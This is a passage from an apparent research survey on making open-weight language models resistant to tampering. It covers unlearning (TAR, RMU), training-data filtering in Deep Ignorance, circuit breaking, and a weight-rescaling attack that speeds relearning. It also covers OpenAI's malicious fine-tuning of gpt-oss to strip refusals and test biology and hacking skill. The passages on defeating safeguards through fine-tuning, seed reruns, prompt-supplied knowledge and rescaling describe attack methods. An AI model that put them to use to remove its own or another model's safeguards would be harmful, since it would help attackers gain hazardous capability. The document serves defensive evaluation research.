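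RMU looked nearly as good as TAR until it was attacked. TAR withstood attacks on average, but it lowered the model's ordinary ability by 10.6 percentage points. Since guessing earns 25%, that drop removed about 30% of the biology model's above-chance score. Few companies would choose a model with that loss over an undefended one.

The biology results also varied widely around the average. Of the 26 attacks, 18 left the model scoring 30% or below, close to guessing, but four raised its score to 60% or more. TAR was less reliable against LoRA and similar fine-tuning methods that need little computing power, which are the ones an attacker with few resources would choose.

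TAR also depends on which attacks the developer simulates. Tamirisa and colleagues added to the simulations a type of attack that had broken an earlier version. The average score after attacks of that type then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. A developer can therefore patch known weaknesses, but only before release.

Honest users can still adapt a TAR model to some extent. Fine-tuning the biology-protected version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its hazardous knowledge score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But the fine-tuned model may perform badly if a user's data contains material from the forget set, which could happen to a biology company with no harmful intent.

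The main claim of the TAR paper weakened between versions. In the August 2024 abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues said that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and they reported tests of up to 5,000 steps. The version for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, says "hundreds", and most of its attacks run for 500. Between the two versions, they had found two faults. Some of the text meant to preserve ordinary ability contained a good deal of hazardous material, and a software problem caused the test attacks to present data in orders already used in training. After they corrected the ordering, the results of 1,000-step attacks varied from run to run, but the results at 500 steps stayed consistent in nearly all of their tests.

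### The retests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR independently. They repeated three of TAR's own attacks on the published biology model, using TAR's code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements such as the order of the training examples.

The original paper reported two of these attacks as complete failures and the third as a partial success, at about 45% on WMDP biology. In the reruns, each attack exceeded 60% at least once. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they were genuine results, but each was a single sample from results that varied widely.

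A laboratory comparison might report the average of such runs, but an attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best result. If one run in five succeeds, the attacker should expect to pay for five runs, so *R* in the cost formula rises only fivefold.

In the MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) found the same inconsistency. An identical attack succeeded from some starting points and failed from others, although TAR still made the model harder to tamper with than one without safeguards.

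Qi and colleagues then varied other parts of the test:

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning software in place of TAR's own | Attacks became steadier and generally more successful |
| Small changes to the training settings | An attack that had sometimes failed now succeeded consistently |
| Harmless training data in place of hazardous data | The model still recovered most of its WMDP biology score |
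| The model's usual chat format, with full written answers | The first published TAR model rose from about 25% to over 45% |

A revised TAR model was no longer vulnerable to the chat format, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. When tested on a wider range of tasks than Tamirisa and colleagues had used, it also performed notably worse than the original Llama model.

Qi and colleagues traced much of the protection to numerical instability at the start of an attack, which could wreck the model before it recovered anything. This instability is an obstacle for a careless attacker, but the protection is fragile because it depends on how the attacker runs the training rather than on what knowledge the model contains.

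Qi and colleagues also object to averaging results across attacks. In the 2024 version, 20 of the 28 biology attacks were variations of one approach on one dataset, and only two used LoRA, which Tamirisa and colleagues had found to break most of the protection. Adding more weak variations would have improved TAR's average without making the model safer. Qi and colleagues prefer the practice of safe manufacturers, whose ratings specify what kind of attack a safe withstands and for how long, such as 15 minutes against an expert with common tools.

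*TamperTest* judged TAR differently, multiplying safety by ordinary ability every 100 steps during 500-step attacks. TAR came last of 11 models, scoring 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text, while an undefended Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 0.316. TAR scored very high on safety, at 0.917, but only 0.144 on ability. Safety here means the share of WMDP biology questions that the model got wrong, so the TAR model answered only about 8% correctly. That is far below guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

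Tamirisa and colleagues consider such a collapse acceptable because the attacker is the one who wants a working model after tampering. This is a fair point for nonproliferation, and a low *TamperTest* score does not show that TAR helps attackers. The successful reruns by Qi and colleagues are stronger evidence against TAR, because a model that scores above 60% on WMDP has clearly not collapsed.

### Was the knowledge hidden or relearned?

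When an unlearned model recovers knowledge, unlearning may have only blocked access to that knowledge while leaving it in the weights, or it may have removed the knowledge and the attacker's data quickly taught it again.

An attacker can uncover hidden knowledge with a short training run and may not need any dangerous material. To replace missing knowledge, the attacker has to find suitable expert material, judge whether it is correct and prepare it for training, so *R* then includes expertise as well as computing.

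Most tampering tests cannot distinguish the two explanations, because they fine-tune the model on the subject it was supposed to forget. RMU's recovery to 64.9% is compatible with either. The speed of recovery is suggestive but not conclusive. In one biology attack on LLMU, another unlearning method, the model took fewer than 20 steps to return to the range where its hazardous knowledge recovers. That seems too fast for learning a specialist subject from nothing, but a model with a good general grounding in biology might learn quickly.

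Asking in a different way is a better test because it doesn't change the weights, so the model cannot relearn anything. A change of format and a fuller reading of its answers raised the first TAR model's score by about 20 points. The work of Kuo and colleagues on getting harmful answers without fine-tuning provides similar evidence.

Training on harmless data can also help show whether an ability was removed or only suppressed. If a model regains the ability from data that contains nothing about it, the ability was probably still there. TAR's recovery on harmless data is consistent with this, although the data came from a biology collection and may have included some related facts. Qi and colleagues found clearer evidence with RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful requests towards random noise. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, the model largely went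 back to answering harmful requests. However, that experiment tested willingness to answer more than expert knowledge.

The most direct test of unlearning trains the unlearned model and a model that never had the knowledge on the same material. If the unlearned model learns it faster, some of the knowledge remained. This test requires a comparison model trained from the start on filtered data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

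The failed probes in the WMDP paper don't prove that the knowledge was removed, because a simple probe detects only information that a layer represents in a simple form. It can miss knowledge that remains in the weights but no longer reaches the activations. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, states its conclusion about RMU in its title. For TAR and RepNoise, the experiments suggest that the methods hide knowledge rather than remove it.

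This result is unsurprising given the loss functions. RMU's forget loss rewards scrambled activations on hazardous text, and TAR's rewards uncertain predictions. Neither directly rewards erasing a fact. A model can lower either loss by learning to recognise hazardous text and then disrupting its own processing, which would also explain why a single hazardous word can spoil the answer to a harmless question.

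### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

If an unlearned model's weights still hold the hazardous knowledge, a developer can use distillation to train a new model from random weights. Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", in this case the unlearned model. The teacher's outputs reveal little about the hazardous subject, and the student has no earlier knowledge to uncover.

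*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) concludes that distilling an unlearned model into a student makes the unlearning more robust. Its experiments include Korean and English language tasks and arithmetic tasks, with teachers unlearned by RMU and two other methods. The paper compares how quickly the unlearned teacher, the distilled student and a model trained on filtered data relearn the missing ability. This comparison can distinguish hidden knowledge from relearned knowledge.

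Distillation in these experiments in effect repeated pre-training, because the student used the same dataset and took the same number of training steps. The teacher also has to process all the text. By a common rule of thumb, processing text takes about a third as much computing as training on it, so with a teacher of the same size, distillation would take about 1.3 times as much computing as the original pre-training. For a leading model, that is far more than RMU needs to adjust three layers. A developer can avoid the second run by filtering the data instead, but only by deciding to do so before training begins.

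Less compute-intensive alternatives have not shown a clear gain. *TamperTest* also covered two other defended versions of Llama 3. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training, scored 0.321, and representation rerouting, which disrupts its internal representation of hazardous material, scored 0.297. The undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316, and differences this small mean little with only 100 questions per benchmark.

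Research on more efficient unlearning often still relies on multiple-choice accuracy. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), which examines whether unlearning needs repeated tuning, uses this measure with Zephyr-7B for its WMDP evaluation. The TAR retests showed that this kind of score can fall to chance while much of the knowledge remains.

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a problem that none of these benchmarks measures. If an attacker has an AI model that can do the engineering needed to remove a safeguard, tamper resistance depends mostly on how much that work costs. Trying several seeds and adjusting settings was enough to defeat TAR, and a coding agent could do that routine work instead of a skilled developer.

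## The Deep Ignorance experiment in filtering training data

Unlearning may leave much of the dangerous knowledge in the weights. The alternative is to filter it out of the training data, which should leave an attacker nothing to uncover. Testing this is expensive because researchers have to train at least two models from scratch, one on all the data and one on the filtered data, and compare them.

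In *Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to keep hazardous biology out of models with 6.9 billion parameters by filtering their training data. The team, from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used a computing contract worth $476,000. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, so "hazardous" here refers to the safer, neighbouring knowledge that its questions cover.

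### How the filter works

The training data consisted of 500 billion tokens of English web pages, followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions. The web pages alone made up about 410 million documents. O'Brien and colleagues picked out suspicious documents with a check that took little compute, then judged them with a more careful one.

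The first check, which takes little compute, is a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. A language model extracted candidate terms from papers that WMDP's developers had labelled as related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled biology papers were in the threat-related ones. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, which included about 92% of the web documents, went straight into the training data. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related.

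The more careful check is a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material in other forms. They set the classifier to remove any document with more than about a 1% estimated chance of being threat-related. This threshold also removes a good deal of harmless biology.

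Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building the two-step filter and running it over all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as many. The percentage should be lower for larger models, because the computation needed for filtering depends mainly on the amount of text, while the computation needed for training also grows with the number of parameters.

The main comparison uses two versions of the filter:

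- The strong filter removes everything the blocklist flags, which came to 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later ones.
- The weak filter treats the web pages in the same way, but in the later data it sends flagged documents to the classifier. This removed 5.0% of the later documents. O'Brien and colleagues filled the gap with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so that the model still saw plenty of science.

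Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, whether filtered or not, so differences in the amount of training cannot explain the results.

### What the filtered models knew

WMDP turned out to be easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% in biology, and three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly when they saw only the options. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions for one version of the test. For another, they hid the options and counted whichever of the answers the model gave the highest probability as its choice.

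The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing scores 25% on the three WMDP rows.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| WMDP biology, without the guessable questions | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

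The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but scored nine or ten points above guessing when the options were shown, even without the easiest questions. They may have kept some knowledge or skill at multiple choice. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between the models, because the unfiltered and weak-filter models both gained about two points when O'Brien and colleagues gave them extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents.

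Filtering did little damage to general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak-filter model has a higher average score than the unfiltered one, but nearly all of the difference comes from a seven-point rise on a single reading test and is more likely due to chance than to filtering. TAR, by comparison, lowered the biology model's general ability by more than ten points.

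These were not strong models, however. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scores 72%. There was therefore less knowledge for filtering to keep out than there would be with a stronger model.

### Anthropic's filtering study

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch on data with and without material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on the hazardous WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, prose and code.

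A drop of 2.9 points seems tiny next to the 12 or 13 points in the first row of the table above, but Anthropic's unfiltered model knew much less to begin with. A fairer comparison is the share of the above-chance score that the filter removed:

share removed = (score before − score after) / (score before − 25)

For Anthropic's model this is 2.9 / 8.7, or 33%. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, on all the biology questions, it is 42% with the weak filter and 46% with the strong one. The comparison is rough because the tests cover different subjects, but two teams using different data and classifiers found effects of broadly similar size.

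Chen and colleagues also learned that a classifier can do well in testing and badly in use. They compared six ways of detecting harmful documents on examples written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and a perfect score is 1. Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole training set, so they used a small fine-tuned classifier that scored 0.94. They also tried having Sonnet check what the small classifier flagged. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly *better* on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because real web pages differ from the invented examples.

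Anthropic sells access to hosted models. In this study, Chen and colleagues did not test fine-tuning attacks or the effect of supplying the missing information in a prompt, leaving both to future work. For open-weight models, *Deep Ignorance* is therefore much more informative than this study.

### Which abilities filtering can remove

Filtering is unlikely to work equally well for everything a developer wants to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues tested two existing models with 1.7 billion parameters, one trained on data without toxic and otherwise harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was easier to steer into bad behaviour by including examples of it in the prompt. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness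 or compliance with harmful requests, which require no special facts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Casper and colleagues doubt that it can separate abilities as closely connected as attacking and defending computers. A programmer who learns to find and fix a security flaw has also learned most of what it takes to find and exploit one, so no blocklist can separate the documents that teach defence from those that teach attack. They also mention a 2025 test in which filtering did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and leave open whether models can acquire dangerous abilities from harmless data. A model that is good at chemistry and reasoning might work out some of what the filter removed.

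### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 threat-related papers that accompany WMDP. Two passes through the collection came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. None of the ten earlier studies they compared had gone beyond 3,000 steps. They ran the attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The test was demanding because WMDP's developers had drawn the benchmark's questions from the same kind of papers.

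Every model's score rose, but the filtered models still scored noticeably lower at the end than the unfiltered one. After a small amount of fine-tuning, unfiltered models with circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after pre-training, again scored as high as the unfiltered model without it.

The contrast was even clearer after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which did not change the filtered models' knowledge of threats but quickly undid circuit breaking. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and that circuit breaking had only hidden it.

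O'Brien and colleagues call the protection from filtering "tamper resistance" rather than "tamper robustness" because they expect that anyone with enough good data could teach a filtered model the missing subject. They hope it is enough to stop attackers who have little data. Computing power is no obstacle, since the attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour. Someone who can run 100 training steps can probably run 10,000, and a few thousand more would add little to the cost.

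The data may cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues estimate from the cost of producing WMDP that a good fine-tuning set might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. They think genuinely dangerous material could be even harder to assemble, but they do not know how much its quality affects the attack. If they are right, filtering raises *R*, the one-off cost of removing the safeguard, from the few dollars Volkov reported for removing refusals to tens of thousands. That would deter most individuals until somebody posted a retrained copy.

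The models were also small by 2026 standards, and the evidence on scale is mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents becomes more effective as models grow. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on the filtered text needed about 7,000 times as much computing to reach a given level of performance on the unwanted subject. However, that figure is for a model that never sees the missing material, and an attacker would supply it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning protein models on the missing material restored the lost ability almost completely, though larger models required more resources.

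Besides filtering the training data, O'Brien and colleagues tried adding thousands of rewritten papers full of false biology, hoping the model would learn errors that an attacker would have to correct. This did not work, and in several tests the model scored higher on the hazardous questions, possibly because the false papers still made it more familiar with biology and better at guessing.

Glarou and Jaggi had more success with a simpler idea in *DETER* (2026). They interrupted ordinary pre-training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. The increase is large, but the model was small and the experiment covered medicine in general.

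### Dangerous information in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if somebody puts it in the prompt. This is the main limit of filtering training data, and better filtering would not remove it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of one threat-related paper. In the closed-book version, the prompt contained only the question, and the filtered models did little better than guessing. In the open-book version, the prompt also included the summary, and the filtered models came close to the unfiltered one. They did not quite match it, perhaps because background knowledge helps in understanding a technical passage.

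The open-book test imitates a search tool that always finds the right document. Many AI systems now have tools that search the web and add the results to the prompt, so a user may not have to look for anything. In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) played down this danger, arguing that if the information was easy to find, a person could search for it directly and would gain little from having the model do it.

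For a hosted model, the same weakness can be useful. A provider could train one filtered model for everybody and keep the sensitive papers in a separate database. Vetted virologists would get answers that draw on the database, and other users would get answers from the filtered model alone. The provider would then rely on both filtering in the weights and identity checks in deployment. This works only if the provider controls what reaches the prompt, because someone running a downloaded copy can put anything in the prompt.

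### Circuit breaking and the combined attack

To prevent a model from using information in its prompt, a developer has to interfere with how the model processes the subject. Circuit breaking does this by adding a small set of weights at several layers. The developer trains these weights to leave the model's activations unchanged on ordinary text and to make them orthogonal to the original activations on hazardous text, so that later layers can no longer use the information the original activations carried. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a version with latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's activations to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them.

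Circuit breaking made up for the gap in filtering. Filtered models with either version of it resisted answering the hazardous questions even when the prompt contained the relevant summary. The combination also did better than filtering alone when the prompt included 16 solved examples or when an attacker tampered directly with the activations, and about as well on the remaining tests.

No defence in the study, including the combination of data filtering and circuit breaking, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text in the prompt. The combination probably failed because each half of the attack defeats one of the safeguards. Fine-tuning removes circuit breaking (even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text can do this), and the prompt supplies the facts that filtering kept out. Two safeguards protect better than one against an attacker who knows only one method,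 but anyone who has the weights can defeat them one at a time.

### Rewriting the weights to relearn faster

An independent test in October 2026 questioned even the resistance to fine-tuning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, started from the fact that many different sets of weights describe exactly the same model. Suppose that two weights, *a* and *b*, affect the output only through their product. Then *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 give the same output as *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.25. But fine-tuning adjusts *a* and *b* separately. For a small step of ordinary gradient descent, the basic method of training, the change in the product is proportional to

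*a*² + *b*²

which is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second. The second model gives the same answers today and learns about eight times as fast tomorrow.

Large language models contain pairs of weights like this. Rosati and colleagues rescaled these pairs in the strong-filter model from *Deep Ignorance* to make it learn faster, and in the unfiltered model to make it learn more slowly. The rescaling takes one pass through some of the weights and requires no data or training. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,172 WMDP biology questions over 293 updates and tested each on 100 others. The table gives averages over three runs.

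| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

After its weights were rewritten, the filtered model reached the same training accuracy as the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model had trained on all the hazardous papers, but slowing it down made it look more tamper-resistant than the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is simply an artefact of how the weights are written, and that filtering may have little or no effect once this is accounted for.

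Their results support a narrower claim, because training accuracy partly measures the model's memory of answers it has just seen. On new questions, rewriting closed about 60% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, leaving the filtered model six points behind. With only 100 questions, a six-point difference could easily be chance, so the test does not settle whether any gap remained. The pool also included the 405 questions that a model can answer without reading them, and the model may have improved partly by learning to exploit those.

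The comparison is also incomplete. Rosati and colleagues made the filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered model learn more slowly, but they did not try to speed up the unfiltered model, which might have put it ahead again. They used three runs, one training budget and one basic training method, and they say that other methods need their own analysis. Their attack used about 1,200 questions with answers, whereas the original attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of scientific papers, so their results give little evidence of how long a filtered model would take to learn a whole subject from the literature.

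Still, whether the unfiltered model would have retrained faster hardly matters for nonproliferation, because the attacker has the filtered model and wants to know how long that one will take to retrain. After 293 updates on a single GPU, the rewritten copy scored 54% on new questions, roughly what the unfiltered model scored on the full set before any attack. A developer who reports that a model withstood a certain number of training steps now has to show that it also does so after an attacker rewrites the weights. Rescaling the weights before release to slow retraining would not solve this, because an attacker can reverse the rescaling just as easily.

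### An example with one weight

Rosati and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, that the amount of hazardous information in a model does not determine how fast the model can relearn. Their simplest example is a model with a single weight θ, which is also its output. The hazardous "fact" is a number *Y* that is either +1 or −1, and the loss is

½(θ − *Y*)²

Training starts at θ = 0 and includes one hazardous example, which pulls θ towards *Y*, and many safe examples, which pull it back towards 0. Each training step covers half the remaining distance. If the hazardous example comes last, θ ends at +0.5 or −0.5, and the loss is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. If ten safe examples follow it, they halve θ ten times, which leaves θ within 0.0005 of zero and the loss at almost exactly 0.5.

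The two models contain the same amount of information about *Y*, although the second appears to have lost it. The second model's weight is still slightly above or below zero, and *Y* can be read from its sign with certainty.

Now an attacker fine-tunes each model on the hazardous example with step size γ. Every step multiplies the distance from θ to *Y* by (1 − γ) and therefore the loss by (1 − γ)². To get from a starting loss *L* to a target loss ε takes

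steps = log(*L*/ε) / (−2 log(1 − γ)), rounded up

With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the denominator is 0.211 in natural logarithms. A starting loss of 0.125 gives 2.53 / 0.211 = 11.99, so recovery takes 12 steps. A starting loss of 0.5 gives 3.91 / 0.211 = 18.6, so recovery takes 19 steps.

| Training data | Information about *Y* in the weight | Starting loss | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous example last | Complete | 0.125 | 12 |
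| Hazardous example followed by ten safe ones | Complete | Just under 0.5 | 19 |
| No hazardous example | None | 0.5 | 19 |

The filtered model, in the last row, has a weight that stays at zero and contains no information about *Y*, but attacking it takes as long as attacking the model that kept the fact and hid it. With a step size of 1, the filtered model would recover in a single step.

Real models are more complex than this example. Learning the fact here means changing one number, whereas learning virology means adjusting billions, and a filtered model may lack the intermediate concepts that make the subject easy to pick up. Still, the example shows that a developer cannot prove a model is hard to retrain just by proving that the dangerous data was left out of training. The developer has to test how hard it is by attacking the model.

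### O'Brien's reassessment

By autumn 2026, O'Brien had become more critical of filtering than his own paper had been. He wrote that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or put that material in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* had reported both findings, but he thought it gave too favourable an impression by presenting them as limits on a success. He expected aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models became more capable.

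O'Brien also withdrew the footnote's argument that a model would add little for someone who could search for the information. That had seemed reasonable in 2025, but a year later he was getting a great deal of help from AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock, even though he can program well himself. An attacker who finds the right papers may likewise gain a lot from a model that can read and apply them. O'Brien wants open-weight developers to invest in methods that stop a model both from learning a dangerous subject and from reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt. He thinks nobody yet knows how to do this, and that doing more with existing methods will not be enough.

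Several commenters disagreed with O'Brien, though they did not dispute that filtered models can use what they find in a prompt. One had grown more optimistic about filtering. Another had seen little sign that open-weight developers were presenting it as a complete solution, and asked which companies he meant. A third thought the worry misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models. O'Brien offered Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, but the commenter expected the version Moonshot published to be much less capable than the one it had shown.

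## Two tests of what an open release adds, gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to assume that somebody will eventually undo its safeguards. It can then ask how dangerous the model would be without them, and how much it would add to what people can already get. OpenAI asked both questions in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, made a different kind of case in October 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which O'Brien had offered as a counterexample.

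### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates measure only the released version. One of their biology tests requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and improved its biology skills, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

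To estimate the worst case, Wallace and colleagues used malicious fine-tuning, in which a developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to publish it. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker is a professional team or better in the tiers that Tse and colleagues describe.

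OpenAI used reinforcement learning, with a grader scoring the model's attempts at each task. It started from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and trained it for three things:

- **Compliance.** The grader rewarded answers that complied with unsafe prompts. Refusals of such prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general science questions.
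- **Biology.** The model practised on public and internal biology datasets while using a web browser, because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on biological risk tests.
- **Hacking.** The model worked in a coding environment on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contest problems in which the entrant breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string. It could browse the web, but OpenAI blocked sites that gave away the solutions.

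OpenAI did not publish the altered weights.

### What the attack achieved

Wallace and colleagues compared the result with three open-weight models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the hosted model.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
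| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Diagnosing failed experiments | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It still did worse than human experts at debugging protocols.

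Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser. An attacker may therefore get most of the benefit for much less than the seven-figure budget, since removing refusals from earlier models cost a few dollars and web search is a common feature of AI software.

The hacking results were much weaker. Training raised the score on professional-level contests by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. No model succeeded in any of the five simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next moves, but no method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts on a private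 copy of some software, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

The unmodified gpt-oss never refused a hacking task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing hardly helped either, because the model didn't try it in 74% of cases. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses that a developer would want to fix for ordinary programming customers, namely managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches.

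OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data and filtered out hazardous material. gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. This is weak evidence against the stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because half the data still leaves plenty to learn from.

### Why OpenAI published it, and how long the comparison lasted

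Under OpenAI's internal Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was on average no better than o3. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small, and OpenAI cites this among its reasons for release.

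The paper acknowledges feedback from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but does not describe their criticisms. It lists several weaknesses of its own, which affect the results in different directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But OpenAI also used small training sets and simple agent software, and did not try further pre-training on the biology documents it had filtered out, so a better attacker might have got more out of the model.

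The month before, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, which was more capable than o3 and which OpenAI treated as High for biology. Because o3 was below that danger threshold, a result below o3 was too, which is more informative than a result below the best model available.

Other open-weight models soon caught up with gpt-oss at hacking. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model. Kimi scored 50.5% to gpt-oss's 42.2% on CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, but gpt-oss led by 49.5% to 40.0% on Cybench, a set of contest problems. By July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5.

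That left a clear gap between open and hosted models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. Moonshot's next model closed much of the gap.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model beat the leading open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an independent index of general ability.

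As Moonshot scaled up post-training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the mid-training data, which is selected text used between pre-training and post-training, and to a group of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

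It then ran an unpublished internal test. The model gets the source code of a real program, such as the Linux kernel, with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. To succeed, it must make the program run code the model chooses, with the usual defences switched on. Each model had three attempts at every task, and the second column gives the share of tasks it solved. The last two columns are a rough conversion that assumes all tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent, so a model with success rate *p* solves a task within three attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

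| Model | Solved within three attempts | Implied success rate per attempt | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% | 7.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 43% | 2.4 |
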